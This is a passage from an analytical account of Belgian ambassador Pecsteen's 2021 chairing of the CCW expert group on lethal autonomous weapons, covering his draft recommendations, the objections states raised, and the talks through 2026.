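Rotation probably explains why the chair went to a western country. In Geneva's disarmament talks, states usually work in a western group, an eastern European group and a larger non-aligned group. The chair had already gone to India, from the non-aligned group, and to North Macedonia and Latvia, from the eastern European group, so only the western group had not yet held it. A United Nations report on the 2019 conference of parties to the CCW's protocol on mines shows that they had openly reserved a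 presidency for the eastern European group in a similar way. But other western candidates would not have been hard to find, so rotation alone does not explain the choice of Belgium.

Belgium's earlier work would have made it a credible candidate. It had written papers, helped with the guiding principles and signed a commentary with states from three other continents and with Germany, one of Europe's larger military powers. The ministry mentioned some of this record in its announcement but did not claim that it was why Belgium got the job. Other western countries had been just as active. The Netherlands had also submitted a paper in 2017, and Germany had organised a forum to support the group in April 2020. France may have been a less likely choice because Hwang was to preside over the Review Conference, and the Netherlands because a Dutch ambassador, Robbert Jan Gabriëlse, was chairing the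 parties' postponed 2020 meeting.

There is less evidence that the parties wanted Pecsteen personally. He had useful experience from the Security Council, and by April 2021 he had presided over the Conference on Disarmament. But he had been accredited in Geneva for only ten weeks in November 2020, when the parties were originally due to choose a chair. He does not seem to have spoken for Belgium at the September session, where Reaching Critical Will lists a woman as the Belgian speaker in all five debates that Belgium joined. The ministry announced that "Belgium will chair" the group, without naming him.

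## Chairing the expert group in 2021: proposals, objections and outcome

Pecsteen had until 13 December, when the Review Conference opened, to get recommendations that every party could accept. He wrote a draft and revised it as states objected, but most of it was dropped on the last day of the talks.

The expert group began the year's work with an informal online exchange that ran from 28 June into July. Three formal sessions followed in Geneva, on 3-13 August, 24 September-1 October and 2-8 December. Bruun writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that these sessions gave the group 20 days, the most it had ever had in one year.

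States also sent written proposals, which differed widely. Austria, Brazil and five other countries argued that humanitarian law calls for value judgements that people cannot hand over to machines. The United States and Russia argued that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines might even help armies comply with it. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay formed a new group, which had 13 members by the end of the year. France and Germany submitted an outline, and Pecsteen drew on it for the central idea of his paper.

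### The chair's paper

Halfway through the August session, Pecsteen circulated draft elements for "possible consensus recommendations". Delegations spent the second week discussing them. He issued a revised version on 20 September, four days before the next session opened.

The paper brought together proposals that states had already made, so it is better evidence of what Pecsteen thought they might accept than of what he wanted himself. Under the paper's approach, states would reject as unacceptable "fully" autonomous weapons, meaning systems designed to operate "outside any framework of human command and control". They would regulate "partially" autonomous weapons, which might be lawful. This was a version of the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

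Pecsteen defined "partially autonomous" weapons broadly. If a commander sent a drone to search an area for tanks and it attacked them without further approval, it would count as only partially autonomous, because it would still be operating within a chain of command. Most of the weapons that worried campaigners would therefore have come under the rules for partially autonomous systems, and the strength of the proposal depended on them.

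Pecsteen proposed measures on human control, responsibility, risk reduction and weapon reviews, the legal checks a state makes before it adopts a new weapon. There was more agreement on human control than the public arguments suggested. Richard Moyes, managing director of the campaign group Article 36, saw fairly broad agreement that users should limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and should understand what kinds of target it will attack. A commander could apply limits like these in practice.

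Moyes nevertheless thought Pecsteen could have cut the September version by half without losing any meaning. In an Article 36 podcast recorded before the December session, he complained that much of it repeated existing law and practice, and that it had far more on reducing risks than on what the risks were. He thought some of this material was a concession to Britain, which liked to talk about its existing weapon reviews. The repetition made the paper look more substantial than it was, although repetition is useful under a consensus rule because states find it hard to object to what they have already accepted.

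### The argument over "fully autonomous" weapons

Moyes (2021) had a more serious objection to the definition of fully autonomous weapons. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, he argued that it was implausibly narrow. Switching a weapon on at a chosen moment already implies some human control, so the definition, read literally, would cover only a weapon that started operating before anyone had decided to use it. His example in the podcast was a machine that got up halfway through production and walked off.

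He also thought the definition missed the real danger. A weapon can belong to a military command structure even if its user has no practical understanding of how it works. Its effects may then be unpredictable, and the user cannot properly answer for them. Pecsteen's definition would not have ruled out such a weapon.

Moyes proposed a different test, based on the legal judgements commanders have to make about individual attacks. To make those judgements, they must be able to predict what a weapon will do in a particular place. They can do that only if they understand the system, it works reliably, and they can limit where and for how long it operates. A state could apply this test to an actual weapon, whereas nobody was planning to build one that no command structure would ever control.

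This criticism is hard to answer on the substance. The best defence of the definition is tactical, because states will readily give up a weapon that none of them wants. Agreement on even an empty category would have recognised that some degree of autonomy is unacceptable, and states could have tried to widen the category later. Moyes himself called that recognition strategically vital. But he feared that governments would announce that they had rejected "fully autonomous weapons" and then carry on as before. He blamed this risk on the formula's origins with France and other states, and did not accuse Pecsteen of intending it.

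Moyes also regretted that Pecsteen had left out a ban on weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for a limit of this kind, and Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported it. According to Bruun, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that it was legally feasible. With three generally cooperative European states against it, a chair looking for consensus had little reason to include it.

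Despite these objections, Moyes called the paper "a very positive move". In earlier years delegations had talked past one another, often because they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. Pecsteen's paper gave them a common structure of prohibitions and regulations to debate. States that wanted a treaty could work with it, and so could France and Germany, which preferred a political agreement. Moyes campaigns for a treaty built on this structure, so he had an interest in saying the debate was moving towards it. But he was also the paper's harshest critic on the details, which makes his praise more believable.

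### Objections from states

Britain, India, Russia and the United States rejected both a treaty and the structure of the paper, although they agreed on little else. Moyes writes that states in this camp resisted by saying that existing law was adequate, insisting on the group's long official wording instead of "autonomous weapons", and suggesting that the group could only repeat what it had agreed before. Some also worried that the chair was exceeding his mandate.

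The complaint about the mandate was weak, because the group was due to make recommendations to the Review Conference and someone had to draft them. The states that complained may have been more concerned that using the same structure in every discussion would make it seem agreed.

Other objections were about content, and they came from several directions:

- **Levels of autonomy.** Several delegations doubted that rules could work if they depended on whether a weapon was "fully" or "partially" autonomous.
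- **Lethality.** India, Israel and Russia wanted the group to deal only with lethal weapons. Most states wanted a wider scope, partly because a weapon that does not kill can still break humanitarian law.
- **Human control.** A majority wanted this term in the recommendations. Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it, and delegations went back to arguing over "control", "judgement" and "involvement".
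- **Bias.** Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and the new group of 13 feared that algorithms would amplify social bias when they selected targets, and so make it harder to tell civilians from combatants. Russia and the United States thought it too early to put this in the recommendations.

States disagreed even over a modest proposal to compile the existing humanitarian law that applies to autonomous weapons. Britain and Portugal saw value in a compendium, but Palestine and the Philippines feared it would suggest that existing law was enough. Pecsteen could not simply weaken the text to satisfy one side, because the other side had reasons to object to a weaker text.

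Moyes said that by the end of the September session the paper had been "attacked from all directions". He called it bold but said the group had no chance of adopting it by consensus. The paper also did not make clear whether the agreement Pecsteen was describing was legal or political. Moyes disliked this ambiguity, which Pecsteen later relied on.

### The draft report and "constructive ambiguity"

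In November most delegations attended an informal seminar that France had organised. The same month, Pecsteen turned his proposals into a draft report. Under it, states would first make a political declaration, and the expert group would then get a mandate to work towards an "instrument".

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots used stronger terms in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), describing the draft mandate as one to "negotiate an instrument" in 2022. The difference matters because a state can work towards an instrument for years without ever agreeing to negotiate one.

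Pecsteen asked delegations for "constructive ambiguity", diplomats' term for wording that opponents can each accept because they read it differently, leaving the dispute for later. "Instrument" is a good example. The word can refer to a legal instrument, such as a treaty, or a political one, so supporters of a treaty could hope for one while its opponents remained free to refuse. Pecsteen had been in a similar position at the Conference on Disarmament in February, when Argentina and the United States interpreted the same draft differently.

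The approach did not work here. States that wanted a treaty had reason to find the draft too weak, since it did not promise them one and the declaration might have ended the pressure for one. The draft was too strong for the United States, Britain, India and Russia. It contained the two-tier structure they had refused to accept all year, and an ambiguous word could reassure them only if they were willing to risk the other side's reading prevailing.

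### The result in December

On 8 December, the last day, delegations removed the substance from the report. Stop Killer Robots blamed a small group of states, including those four, for using the consensus rule to block any progress towards regulation. The report made no recommendation on a future mandate, and the expert group left that decision to the Review Conference.

Only a few agreed paragraphs remained. Delegations agreed that it was important to identify good practice in how people and machines work together. Pecsteen's own text survived only as a chairperson's summary, which gives the chair's account of the discussion and does not commit any state to anything. Russia submitted a paper disputing even the summary's status, as it had with the September 2020 session.

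Better drafting might have produced a few more agreed paragraphs, but it probably would not have saved the main proposals, because the states that removed them objected to any new regulation. Pecsteen could have avoided a public defeat by proposing less, but he would have had little to recommend beyond principles the parties had adopted two years earlier.

The Review Conference agreed on a compromise under which the expert group would continue in 2022, with ten meeting days instead of 20. The group was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking the CCW's existing protocols into account as an example. Supporters of a treaty could point to those protocols, which are legally binding, while the other parties could point to the word "possible", which did not commit them to a treaty. The parties had accepted an ambiguous mandate after all, though it was much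 weaker than the one Pecsteen had drafted.

### The chair's text and Belgium's position

Pecsteen's paper did not state Belgian policy. Seven of Belgium's partners in the 2020 commentary made one of the more demanding submissions in 2021, but Pecsteen took his central distinction from France and Germany. Their position lay between those of the states that wanted a treaty and the states that wanted nothing new.

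Belgium took a position as a state in December 2021, when it joined 15 others in a statement on the use of vetoes. Accounts date the statement to either 8 December or 17 December, the final day of the Review Conference. If the earlier date is right, Belgium joined the statement on the day its ambassador, Pecsteen, was closing the expert group's session. By 17 December his work as chair was over, and Belgium could speak more freely.

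### The talks from 2022 to 2026

Brazil's Flávio Soares Damico took over the chair in 2022. The following year the parties asked the group to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the mandate itself now contained the ambiguity that Pecsteen had wanted. The Netherlands, which chaired the group from 2024, developed a two-tier draft. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on the basis of this work, including a majority of the CCW's parties, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September the group adopted a set of elements by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls this a significant breakthrough. The group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without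 intervention by its operator. This description covers far more than Pecsteen's "fully" autonomous category, but it does not ban the weapons it covers. It also leaves unclear which parts of a network of sensors and weapons would count. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

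Belgium was one of seven countries that proposed starting those negotiations at the next Review Conference, in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the proposal during the final night to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November they were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3.30 delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate"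 a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The parties still have to agree on the instrument by consensus and have not decided whether it will be legally binding.
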